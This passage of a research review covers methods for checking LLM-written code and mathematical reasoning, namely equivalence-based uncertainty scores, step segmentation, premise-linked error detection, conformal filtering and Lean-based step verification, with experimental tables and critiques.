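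The raw entailment score held up best on SQL, where it was about level with the equivalence rate. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that this is because SQL reads more like English. A query such as `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable` is nearly an instruction in ordinary words, so the entailment model may partly capture its meaning. Because there were only 270 SQL problems, this explanation is a plausible guess.

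The new judge helped least on Java. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this to the fixed phrases that every Java program needs, which make the samples less varied. The accuracy figures suggest another reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python contest problems but only 53% of the Java exercises, which are supposed to be basic, and all five models solved about half of the Java exercises. When strong and weak models fail equally often on easy problems, the cause is probably systematic, such as a description that leaves out a detail the tests require. A model could then misread the description in the same way every time, so its samples would agree, and even a perfectly accurate judge of equivalence could not detect the error from them.

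One of the three scores based on functional equivalence came first in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and language. In two of the other four, both on SQL, asking the model directly whether its own program was correct worked best. For GPT-4o, this method reached 0.82, compared with 0.78 for functional entropy.

### Errors by the replacement judge

Rice's theorem implies that no judge can be right about every pair of programs. To estimate how often the new judge was wrong, Bouchard and colleagues ran Python and SQL programs, but not Java ones, from the most and least accurate models and compared the results with the judge's groups.

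| | Python | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that mix programs with different results | 3.9% | 3.3% to 6.9% |
| Matching programs outside their main group | 10.3% to 17.9% | 42.4% to 45.1% |

The first row counts only groups with more than one program. For Python, it covers 444 problems where the outputs were easy to compare and leaves out cases with runtime errors. Including these raises the figure to between 5.3% and 6.5%. A finite set of tests can also miss differences, so the true rate of wrong merges may be higher.

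The SQL figures are rougher, because the evaluation recorded only whether each query was right or wrong. Two queries that failed for different reasons counted as having the same result, which makes wrong merges look rarer. The rates in the second row may instead be too high, because programs with matching results are counted as equivalent. A judge that correctly separated two programs could be marked wrong if the tests missed the difference. Bouchard and colleagues therefore treat those rates as upper bounds.

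Wrong merges are the more dangerous mistake, since they can make a model's answers look more consistent than they are. Wrong splits make them look less consistent. If the judge mistakenly removes one program from the group of seven, the groups become 6, 3, 1 and 1, and the entropy rises from 0.86 to 1.12 although no program has changed. Bouchard and colleagues call this conservative because it leads the tool to overestimate uncertainty. But it also gives more correct programs low confidence, which adds work if someone must review each of them.

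The judge's instructions may have contributed to both kinds of error. For Python and Java, the judge is told to accept "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent, but the paper's definition requires matching outputs for all valid inputs. For example, the loop and the formula for adding the integers from 1 to n differ only when n is below −1. A lenient judge could reasonably treat them as equivalent, but a test with n = −3 would separate them. The SQL instructions are much stricter. Under them, two queries are not equivalent if their results would differ on any valid database, which may partly explain why the judge put so many correct queries in separate groups.

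Grouping eleven programs takes at most 55 comparisons, but each is inexpensive because it needs only a one- or two-word verdict. For GPT-4o on Python, generating the ten extra samples cost about 3.6 cents per problem, and judging them cost between 0.2 and 1 cent. Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten in most cases, so the cost can often be reduced further. Bouchard and colleagues still recommend running the programs instead when good tests and a safe place to run them are available.

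All five models date from 2024 and 2025 and come from two companies. Each problem requires a single function or query rather than changes to a large project. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed only about 95 of the Python problems, and current models would fail fewer. The remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by sampling, particularly if a better model makes the same subtle error every time. Better programs would do little to improve grouping by entailment, however, because the entailment model can't tell them apart. Correct programs with different wording, and wrong ones with nearly identical wording, will continue to cause this problem however capable the model that wrote them.

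## Experiments that divide reasoning into steps and link each step to its premises

The experiments with code varied how a tool compares two programs but did not vary how much text it judges at once. To test whether the choice of unit matters, researchers have to divide the same reasoning in different places or vary how much of the earlier reasoning a checker is given with each piece. Most such experiments use mathematical reasoning, and researchers call the pieces steps.

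### Where a step ends

Researchers have no agreed definition of a step. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, note that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. They split reasoning at line breaks, the most common choice. They wanted to detect when a model has stopped building an answer and started rechecking it, so that a program can cut it off, and this requires only a rough idea of what each passage does. Checking a proof requires each step to contain a complete inference, because part of an inference can't be valid or invalid.

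| Where to cut | Advantage | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ends of sentences | Easy to find | "So a² is even, and therefore a is even" contains two inferences |
| Blank lines | Free, and most models write them | An equation ends up apart from the sentence that introduces it |
| A fixed number of tokens | Every check costs about the same | A cut can fall inside an equation |
| Points where the model is unsure | Cuts fall near difficult choices | A confident mistake gets no step of its own |
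| Wherever a second model decides | Cuts can follow the meaning | The cuts change from run to run, and the text may change too |
| Marks by the model that wrote the solution | No second model needed afterwards | The model needs extra training |

Programs are harder to divide than proofs. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews models that score reasoning one step at a time, and concludes that the field has no principled way to decide where a thought begins and ends. In code, a checker that stops after every line may score the start of a loop without its body. If it waits for the end of each function, a single score has to cover everything inside. The survey mentions one system, AdaptiveStep, that divides reasoning according to the model's confidence, and suggests that future models could learn to find the boundaries themselves.

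Long solutions are usually divided into steps at blank lines. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning Jury* that a blank line can split a program, a multi-line calculation or a list of cases. Their rule accepts a blank line as a boundary only if the text before it ends with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so a line that ends in "we have:" stays with the equation below it. But their accuracy figures don't test this rule, because the solutions in their benchmarks were already divided into steps.

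They decided against using a language model to make the cuts because it divides the same text differently each time and may not copy the text faithfully. Unfaithful copying is the worse problem because, as with paraphrased claims, the model might correct a mistake before the checker sees it.

### Models that mark their own steps

In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models to mark steps as they write. They first had Llama 3.1 70B divide correct solutions into steps according to three rules. Each step should serve one purpose, its lines should form an unbroken piece of reasoning, and a new step should begin when the solution enters a new phase. They kept only the divisions that reproduced the original solution exactly, then fine-tuned two smaller models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on these examples.

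Compared with cutting at blank lines, the average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for the smaller model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the larger one. Accuracy on competition problems barely changed, rising from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller model and staying at 73.3% for the larger one.

One of their examples, about a complex number z = x + yi, shows an advantage and a drawback of larger steps. Cutting at blank lines produces a step that reads only "Similarly, for the second term, we have:", which nobody can mark as right or wrong. The new rules put this line in the same step as the equation and the simplification that follow. But the solution also wrongly simplifies z − i + 2 to (x + 2) + yi, when the correct result is (x + 2) + (y − 1)i. Cutting at blank lines makes this faulty equation its own step, while the new rules group it with several other lines, so marking that step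 wrong gives less help in finding the mistake.

Xiong and colleagues trained judges on both kinds of steps to see whether the division affects checking. They labelled each step by having the model finish the solution 16 times from that point. One labelling rule accepted a step if any of the 16 attempts reached the right answer. Another accepted a step if the success rate after it was at least about 80% of the rate before it. Under this second rule, a step that lowered the rate from 60% to 55% would pass, but one that lowered it to 40% would not.

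The judges were then tested on ProcessBench, where they had to find the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on solutions with right final answers and its accuracy on solutions with wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. These are the results for the smaller model.

| Labelling rule | Training | Blank lines | Self-marked steps |
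|---|---|---|---|
| Any attempt succeeds | Fixed examples | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Any attempt succeeds | Reinforcement learning | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Success rate holds up | Fixed examples | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Success rate holds up | Reinforcement learning | 31.0 | 36.2 |

In reinforcement learning, the judge wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and earned a reward when the verdict matched the label. Judges trained this way gained four to five points from the self-marked steps, while the others gained nothing. The self-marked data contained 37% fewer steps (about 3.5 million instead of 5.5 million), so more labelling can't explain the gain. All the judges were tested on the same division into steps, so the experiment shows that larger steps can be better to learn from, but not whether they are easier to judge.

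### Mistakes that a solution later corrects

Labels based on finished attempts also have weaknesses, which *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) examined. A model can correct itself after a wrong step and still reach the right answer, so the wrong step can get a good label. The label also depends on which model finishes the solution. When two models finished the same 1,000 solutions, their labels agreed on only 79% of the steps, and they agreed less on longer solutions.

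Yang and colleagues had a second model divide the text into steps. To keep the original layout from influencing the divisions, they replaced every line break with a space. They asked the model to group related lines and keep separate pieces of reasoning apart, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 of the divided solutions so that it would produce such steps itself.

They also tested three existing step scorers on solutions that all ended with the right answer. Some solutions contained no mistakes, while others contained a mistake that the model later corrected.

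| Step scorer | Accepted, no mistakes | Accepted, corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

Training data for such scorers often stops at the first error, so the scorers learn little about what can follow one. Yang and colleagues proposed two rules for labeling the steps after an error. A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error without correcting it, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Their scorer, trained on labels that followed these rules, reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.83 on individual steps. The best of the five other scorers reached 0.77, but it was trained on different data, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

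Both rules require knowing what a step builds on. We can't tell this from the step's position alone, because the step after a mistake may not depend on the mistake.

### Linking each step to its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, made these links explicit. Their method, PARC, gives every step $s_i$ a set of premises $P_i$, chosen from the earlier steps. Let $F(s_i\mid P)$ be 1 if a checker can verify the step from the set $P$ alone, and 0 if it can't. The premises must satisfy

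$$F(s_i\mid P_i)=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(s_i\mid P_i\setminus\{s_j\})=0\quad\text{for every }s_j\in P_i.$$

The premises linked to a step are enough to check it, but if any one is removed, the rest are not. The links form a dependency graph, with arrows from premises to the steps that use them.

Some steps have more than one possible set of premises. If a solution proves in two ways that n is even, a later step could rest on either proof. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, use a similar definition and choose one minimal set for each step. They also distinguish what a step logically needs from what influenced the model when it wrote the step, which may include earlier text that plays no part in the argument. A dependency graph can therefore represent the argument correctly, which is what matters for checking a proof, without showing how the model reached its answer.

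Suppose a shop buys 12 boxes of 8 pens at $5 a box and sells every pen for $2. A model calculating the profit makes a mistake in its first step and corrects it in the fifth.

| Step | Premises | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 12 × 8 = 86 pens. | None | Error |
| 2. Selling them brings in 86 × 2 = $172. | 1 | Accumulation error |
| 3. The boxes cost 12 × 5 = $60. | None | Correct |
| 4. The profit is 172 − 60 = $112. | 2, 3 | Accumulation error |
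| 5. Wait, 12 × 8 is 96. | None | Correct |
| 6. The profit is 96 × 2 − 60 = $132. | 3, 5 | Correct |

Steps 2 and 4 are accumulation errors because their calculations are valid but depend on the wrong number of pens. Step 3 comes after the mistake but does not depend on it. A checker that rejects everything after the first error would also reject the correct answer in step 6.

PARC produces such labels in three stages. A language model reads the problem and the steps so far, and lists the premises of each new step. The model then checks the step twice, once in isolation for mathematical errors and once against its premises for faulty logic. Finally, a program follows the links and marks every otherwise correct step that has a wrong premise as an accumulation error, so the model never has to detect these errors itself.

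Large models found premises fairly easily. On the school problems in GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% of the premises in the reference labels, and 86% of those it listed were correct. On the harder competition problems in MATH, the figures were 90% and 69%. Mukherjee and colleagues considered missing premises more serious than extra ones, since a checker can ignore an unnecessary premise but can't verify a step without a necessary one.

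They also tried asking about one pair of steps at a time. On correct GSM8K solutions, GPT-4o then found 99% of the premises, but the share of listed premises that were right fell from 89% to 75%. It often included steps that the current step depended on only indirectly. This version also takes many queries, one for every pair.

### What premise links improved

Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to problems from four datasets. Some solutions had the right final answer and some the wrong one. A third group consisted of correct solutions in which GPT-4o had planted an error and changed the later steps to match. In the comparison condition, the checker saw all the earlier steps and labeled the current one as correct, a mathematical error, a logical error or an accumulation error. The scoring treated mathematical and logical errors as one category.

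In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy with all earlier steps and the second is the accuracy with PARC.

| Checker | GSM8K, all solutions | GSM8K, right answers only | MATH, all solutions | MATH, right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5%, 79.8% | 98.3%, 99.8% | 66.5%, 76.5% | 98.6%, 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4%, 81.9% | 98.6%, 94.7% | 69.8%, 75.5% | 96.2%, 77.9% |
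| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.9%, 69.7% | 100%, 90.4% | 56.3%, 66.0% | 98.1%, 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6%, 64.5% | 91.9%, 65.4% | 60.2%, 54.9% | 90.6%, 51.0% |

Overall accuracy rose in every case except for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH. But PARC also made most of the checkers, especially the small ones, reject more correct steps. Llama 3.1 8B missed about 18% of the premises on MATH, which may be part of the reason. Llama 3.1 70B missed only 3% and still lost 18 points on MATH solutions with right answers, so incomplete premises can't be the only cause.

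Most of GPT-4o's improvement on GSM8K solutions with wrong answers came from labelling accumulation errors more accurately. It labelled 45% of them correctly with PARC, compared with 13% when it saw all the earlier steps. Its accuracy rose only from 48% to 55% on steps that contained an error of their own, and fell slightly, from 96% to 94%, on correct steps.

Much of this is probably due to the program that follows the links, which automatically labels the steps that rest on an error once the checker has found it. But the program can't trace an error that the checker missed, and GPT-4o missed nearly half. Better premises wouldn't remove this limit. When GPT-4o used the premises from the reference labels instead of its own, it caught 42% of the accumulation errors, slightly fewer than before.

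PARC also uses more computation, with at least three queries for each step where the comparison condition needs one. Extra queries can raise accuracy even if the steps and the context stay the same. In experiments by Wang and colleagues on juries of language models, three copies of one open model, gpt-oss-120b, compared their findings on the same solution. Each copy was weaker than the leading commercial models in the test, but together they beat some of those models by up to 12 points. More computation helped less when Xiong and colleagues had their larger judge vote eight times on each step, which raised its ProcessBench score by only one to two points.

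A fairer comparison would give the checker all the earlier steps, have it make the same separate checks, and run the same program over the links. Any remaining advantage for PARC would come from hiding irrelevant steps, which Mukherjee and colleagues consider the main benefit. Without that control, the experiment is better evidence for the whole procedure than for any one part.

Another language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, produced most of the reference labels for both premises and errors. Two of the researchers reviewed about a tenth of the data. They found problems with the premises in 4 of 71 samples and with the error labels in 5. An error rate of about 7% is too low to explain a gain of 11 points by itself. Labeling errors matter more if o1-preview and the checkers tend to make the same mistakes, because those mistakes would then be scored as correct.

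Planted errors were easier to find than natural ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o with PARC labelled 87% of the steps correctly in solutions with planted errors, but only 65% in solutions with natural errors. ROSCOE's entailment-based measures may therefore do less well in practice than their high scores on planted errors suggest.

### Filtering steps without breaking the argument

A tool can also remove doubtful steps and show the reader the rest. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an output into claims, judged each one separately, and deleted those that seemed too risky. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can break a mathematical argument.

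In their example, the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on a straight line, and the task is to find p + q. A model wrote the following steps, shortened here and listed with their premises.

| Step | Premises | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The slope is −3/2. | The problem | Yes |
| 2. The slope is also −9/(p − 2). | The problem | Yes |
| 3. Setting these equal gives −3/2 = −9/(p − 2). | 1, 2 | Yes |
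| 4. So p = 8. | 3 | Yes |
| 5. The slope is also (q + 5)/11. | The problem | Yes |
| 6. So −3/2 = (q + 5)/11. | 1, 5 | Yes |
| 7. So q = −16.5. | 6 | No |
| 8. So p + q = −8.5. | 4, 7 | No |

In step 7 the model forgot to subtract 5. The correct value of q is −21.5, so p + q is −13.5.

The claim-by-claim filter removed both wrong steps, but it also removed step 2, which was correct. Every remaining statement was true, yet step 3 now set two slopes equal when the reader had seen only one. Rubin-Toles and colleagues' filter also removed a true step, but the remaining steps didn't need it.

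They call an output coherently factual if its claims come in an order $y_1,\dots,y_n$ such that

$$y_i\text{ is deducible from }(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),\;X\text{ and }C_{\text{true}}\quad\text{for every }i,$$

where $X$ is the problem and $C_{\text{true}}$ is the background knowledge that the solution may use. This knowledge depends on the task and can't include the theorem being proved. Rubin-Toles and colleagues leave "deducible" undefined, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may need an explanation for a student. The definition also ignores relevance, so a true and well-supported digression would count as correct.

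The filter uses a deducibility graph, a dependency graph in which every claim has enough support among its ancestors (its premises, their premises, and so on). GPT-4o drew these graphs. Each claim got a risk score based on how often it appeared in five other solutions to the same problem. The filter removes every claim whose score is above a given limit, then any claim with a removed ancestor.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for controlling error rates, sets the limit using a set of problems for which people have judged the filtered outputs. For each problem, the researchers find the highest limit the filter can use before a wrong or unsupported claim gets through. They sort these values from lowest to highest. With $n$ problems and a tolerated failure rate of $\alpha$, they choose the value in position $\lfloor\alpha(n+1)\rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.

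With 19 problems and a tolerated rate of 10%, for instance, they would choose the second-lowest value. If a new problem is like the other 19, its own highest safe limit is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order. The chance that it falls below the chosen value is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. In general,

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the filtered output is coherently factual})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

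The lower bound holds even if the graphs are poor, as long as people judge the outputs directly and the new problems resemble the old ones. The upper bound requires good graphs and assumes that every unfiltered output contains an error. Both bounds describe an average over many problems, so they don't mean that any particular solution is 90% likely to be right.

On MATH problems, the filter reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping close to 80% of the claims. With a cruder graph, in which each claim depends on all the earlier ones, the filter usually deleted more claims. Linking each claim to its specific premises therefore had a benefit beyond keeping the steps in order.

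The comparison with the claim-by-claim filter comes closer than PARC's to isolating the effect of the links, because both filters used the same kind of claims and risk scores. The newer filter's main extra requirement was one graph for each solution. It was expected to do better on coherence, since the older filter ignores coherence. In a more informative experiment, the model completed the filtered solutions. Without any filtering, 28% of the model's answers were wrong. The table gives the share that were wrong after each kind of filtering.

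| Tolerated failure rate | Claims filtered separately | Claims filtered with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 10% |
| 10% | 17% | 11% |
| 15% | 19% | 14% |

A solution that kept its supporting steps was a better starting point than a set of claims that had each passed a separate test. But at a tolerated error rate of 10%, only 64% of the error-free filtered outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter. The rest were error-free partly because they stopped before reaching a final answer.

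GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions with many claims, which are the ones that most need checking. It also produced nonsensical graphs containing cycles for the biographies from FActScore. The facts in a biography mostly don't follow from one another, so there was little structure for a graph to represent.

### Sentences against linked steps in research proofs

Sun compared a sentence-by-sentence checker with one that records what each step relies on, using 21 proofs from the First Proof challenge, a set of research-level problems. Experts had assessed all 21 proofs. Aletheia, an AI system for mathematics, wrote nine of the eleven valid proofs, and OpenAI's system wrote the other two. Of the ten invalid proofs, eight came from other language models, one from Aletheia and one from OpenAI.

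In Sun's full system, every step starts as open. The model writes out the step in more detail and lists its premises. It can mark the step as verified only if every substantial outside result has a proof or an exact citation. To mark the step as flawed, the model must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference and then recheck it. It can also split a step that is too large. The system accepts a proof once it has verified every step, and rejects it after confirming a flaw or after five rounds without progress.

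A correct verdict on an invalid proof counted only if the checker also identified an incorrect step. The table gives the average number of correct verdicts over three runs.

| Checker | Valid proofs (of 11) | Invalid proofs (of 10) | Total (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
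| Full system | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun describes the full system as clearly better than all three alternatives, although it tied with the sentence-by-sentence version. Even the full system's perfect score on the ten invalid proofs is weak evidence, because a checker that catches 74% of invalid proofs would catch all ten about 5% of the time.

Sun says the sentence-by-sentence version splits the proof mechanically into single sentences, but its instructions call for "small steps" and allow the model to divide them further. Like the full system, this version worked in rounds, could look things up online and checked suspected flaws a second time, but it lacked the lists of premises and the register of outside results. The comparison therefore tests whether keeping these records helps a model that already reads the proof in order, not whether isolated sentences are a good unit for checking.

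The one invalid proof that only the full system caught was the Aletheia proof with the false rule about covering spaces. Sun shortened this proof, added an assumption that specialists take for granted, and ran the full system ten more times. It rejected the proof nine times and identified the right step, but its argument that the step was flawed because it contradicted the context was poor. The step was part of a proof by contradiction, where reaching a contradiction is the goal. The system misjudged the step's purpose even though it had listed the step's premises.

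The full system rejected three valid proofs. One was about certain groups that specialists assume to be linear, meaning that matrices can represent them. The general definition doesn't guarantee this, so the system did not assume it. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the system accepted the proof.

The log of that successful run shows a practical benefit of linking steps. Several steps were still open, but the links showed that most of them depended on two missing results. The system also withdrew an objection because the theorem it had cited was about a different construction. Once it had established the two results, it could verify the remaining steps in order. A list of separate scores would have shown several doubtful steps, but not that most of them had the same causes.

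Moving from whole proofs to the sentence-by-sentence version raised Codex's average from 15.33 to 18 correct verdicts. That change combined smaller pieces with repeated attempts, more computation and a second check of each flaw, so the gain can't be attributed to the smaller pieces alone. Adding the lists of premises then didn't change the total, although it requires the model to write considerably more. Sun doesn't claim this format is the best, and suggests that a simpler record that only separates the proof's own statements from outside results might work as well.

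## Experiments that turn proof steps into statements a computer can check

In most of the experiments so far, a language model decided whether a step followed from its premises. A proof assistant can settle that question mechanically, but first someone has to translate the step and its premises into a formal language. Much of the risk of error then moves from judging the step to translating it.

### What Lean checks

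Most of these experiments use Lean. A user writes a formal statement and then a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic builds part of a detailed proof object, and a small program called the kernel checks the finished object. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing else, so a bug in a tactic can't make it accept a wrong proof. Most users rely on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems.

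Lean allows the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which is useful in unfinished work. Users can find these gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. The Lean manual describes three axioms as standard and harmless. If the list includes "sorryAx", the proof, or something it depends on, is incomplete.

None of this shows that the formal statement means what its author intended. According to the Lean manual, a successful check is meaningful only if the reader believes that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Lean can't check this because it never processes the informal text.

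*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" to illustrate the problem. (A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends.) Here are three Lean versions of the sentence, translated back into English.

| Version | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | If K is compact and not empty, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | The intended theorem |
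| Missing condition | If K is compact, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | False, because K may be empty |
| Swapped quantifiers | If K is compact and not empty, then for every y in K, some x in K has f(y) ≤ f(x). | Trivially true, because x can be y |

All three are well-formed, so they compile. The second does limited harm because nobody can prove it. The third is more dangerous because it has a one-line proof, and a reader who overlooks the order of the quantifiers will think Lean has confirmed the theorem.

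The faithful version differs from the literal one by adding the condition that K must not be empty, which the English sentence leaves out. A good translator adds conditions that mathematicians take for granted but must not add ones that repair the author's mistakes, and telling these apart requires mathematical judgement.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) scores whether a formal statement compiles separately from whether it is faithful to the original. None of its 227 statements from university textbooks has a single correct translation to compare with, and 18 of them were false as written or had lost their context. *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark for theorem provers, still has a human expert approve every Lean statement.

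Some systems try to prevent bad translations through instructions in the prompt. *AIProver* (2026) has the model match each clause of the English theorem to part of the Lean statement, then look for anything in the Lean statement that isn't in the English, which the prompt calls "the half that gets skipped". The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids weakening a claim to make it provable, and tells the model that a faithful statement with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, is better than a proved statement that misrepresents the original.

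### One case split, from text to verdict

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first wrong step (first-error localization), as in ProcessBench. It describes two obstacles, locality and drift in translation.

Checking each step separately matters because a proof that a implies c doesn't show that the steps from a to b and from b to c are sound. Take the argument "n is divisible by 12, so it is divisible by 8, so it is divisible by 4." The conclusion follows from the premise, but the first step is wrong because 12 is not divisible by 8. A powerful prover makes this problem worse, because it can prove the conclusion without using the flawed step. The formal statement can also drift from the original claim, for instance by dropping an assumption or reversing an implication.

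One of their examples is a proof with separate cases for odd and even m. The odd case should lead to (n, m) = (1, 1) and the even case to (3, 2). The equation 3^m = 2^n + 1 can serve as the problem here, since these are its only solutions in positive integers.

FaithSieve first has a language model break the proof into small steps without correcting any mistakes. The model then writes the proof state before and after each step, which produces a tree.

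| State | Assumptions | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m and n are positive integers, and 3^m = 2^n + 1 | (n, m) is (1, 1) or (3, 2) |
| 0.0 | The same, and m is odd | (n, m) = (1, 1) |
| 0.1 | The same, and m is even | (n, m) = (3, 2) |

The move from state 0 to the two states below it is one local unit, and the model labels it as a case split. Because Lean checks take a lot of compute, the model also rates how suspicious each unit looks. FaithSieve then picks the earliest suspicious unit and up to six units before it to check. On the olympiad proofs, it selected about five units out of sixteen on average.

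The label determines the proof obligation. For a case split, the cases must cover every possibility. If a step adds a fact and also changes the goal, FaithSieve creates two obligations, so that the new fact can't serve as a premise before anything has checked it. In our example, the obligation is that m is odd or even, which in Lean could read:

```lean
theorem parity_cases (m n : ℕ) (hm : 0 < m) (hn : 0 < n)
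    (h : 3 ^ m = 2 ^ n + 1) : Odd m ∨ Even m
```

The assumptions are in brackets, and the conclusion follows the last colon.

Before trying to prove this, FaithSieve scores the translation. With $m$ for the obligation (not the number in the example), $\hat m$ for the Lean statement and $C$ for the context, the faithfulness score is

$$S_{\text{faith}}(m,\hat m;C)=\sqrt{S_{\text{prem}}\cdot S_{\text{conc}}}\;\cdot S_{\text{hol}}.$$

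A language model supplies the numbers for all three scores. $S_{\text{prem}}$ is the average degree to which the Lean statement preserves the original assumptions, and $S_{\text{conc}}$ is the same for the conclusion. $S_{\text{hol}}$ averages five ratings of the whole statement, including whether it checks the same step, keeps the direction of the implication and is nontrivial.

Suppose the translation adds the assumption that m is odd. The theorem is now trivial and shows nothing about even m. The first two scores are still both 1, because every original assumption and the conclusion still have a match. These scores average over what the original contains and ignore anything the Lean statement adds. Only $S_{\text{hol}}$ can fall. If the model rates the statement 0.25 for checking the same step, 0 for avoiding triviality and 1 on the other three points, the final score is 0.65, and whether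 the statement passes depends on the threshold.

The model revises any translation that fails this faithfulness check. Lean runs for up to ten minutes on each translation that passes. FaithSieve tries to prove statements that look right, and to prove the negation or find a counterexample for those that look wrong.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Lean accepts a proof of the statement | Passed |
| Lean accepts a proof of the negation or a counterexample | Refuted |
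| Time runs out, or no translation passes the gate | Inconclusive |

Pure arithmetic, such as 3 + 4 = 7, goes to a calculation program instead. FaithSieve then reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If there is none, a language model makes the final judgment from all the evidence.

The parity obligation is easy to prove, but small units don't fully solve the locality problem. Suppose the author had used a worse split, "m is either 1 or even", without explaining why m can't be 3, 5, 7 and so on. The claim is true because the equation's only solutions have m = 1 and m = 2. A strong prover could solve the whole problem, confirm the claim and return "passed" for a step that the author never justified.

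One error that FaithSieve caught also shows that a formal verdict covers only the statement checked. A proof had derived 12a − 2b = 20 and 9a + b = 14, then concluded that a = 4/3. Lean accepted a proof that a is not 4/3, but it did not check the explanation printed beside that proof, which gives the correct value as 4/5. That value is also wrong, since the equations give 30a = 48 and so a = 8/5.

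### What improved, and which parts mattered

Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad proofs in algebra and number theory and on 200 university-level proofs. GPT-4o wrote the proofs and was not told to make mistakes, and mathematics PhD students marked the first error in each. The researchers compared FaithSieve with a direct judge, in which GPT-5.4, the model FaithSieve also uses, read the whole proof and named the first wrong step.

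| | Olympiad, direct | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Correct proofs flagged as wrong | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Wrong proofs flagged at the wrong step | 56 | 43 | 24 | 16 |

FaithSieve raised fewer false alarms and located errors more accurately, but it didn't catch more of the wrong proofs. This is plausible for a tool based on Lean, since a formal proof can confirm a valid step that a language model wrongly flags.

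Wang and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time on the olympiad proofs. The table gives the share of exactly right answers.

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 72.3% | 53.7% |
| Tree of proof states only | 75.7% | 65.7% |
| Local units reviewed, no formal evidence | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Formal evidence, no local units | 60.9% | 62.3% |
| Formal evidence, no faithfulness gate | 70.9% | 70.9% |
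| Full system | 81.4% | 74.0% |

For GPT-5.4, reviewing local units without formal evidence beat direct judging by only 1.1 points, or four proofs out of 350, and formal evidence added another eight points. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, gained 17 points from the local units and only three more from formal evidence. Splitting a proof into smaller units seems to help most when the judge struggles with the whole proof.

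GPT-5.4 did worse with formal evidence but no gate (70.9%) than with no formal evidence (73.4%). A proof of the wrong statement can mislead the final judgement because it looks like strong support for the step.

The version without local units did worst with GPT-5.4, and Wang and colleagues take this as direct support for small units. But the direct judge also read the original large steps and scored 11 points higher, so large steps alone can't explain the drop. The later stages were built for small units and reused saved results from the full system, so they may have worked badly with larger units.

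### Human audits and computing cost

Wang and colleagues also had people check the intermediate stages. The division into small steps preserved the first error in 43 of 50 proofs and lost it in the other seven before any checking began. The screening worked better, covering the first error in 23 of 25 wrong proofs.

The faithfulness gate failed to reject most of the unfaithful statements. Two experts reviewed 135 Lean statements and judged 20 of them unfaithful, and the gate had accepted 13 of those 20. It also accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones. About 11% of the accepted statements were unfaithful, compared with 15% of all the statements. Of the 13 unfaithful statements it accepted, six were trivial, five added or strengthened an assumption, and five weakened the claim (some did more than one). The first two parts of the score can't detect added assumptions.

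These figures are hard to reconcile with GPT-5.4's loss of more than ten points without the gate. One possible explanation is that the gate also sends bad translations back with a report on what to fix, so some statements may have improved before the experts saw them.

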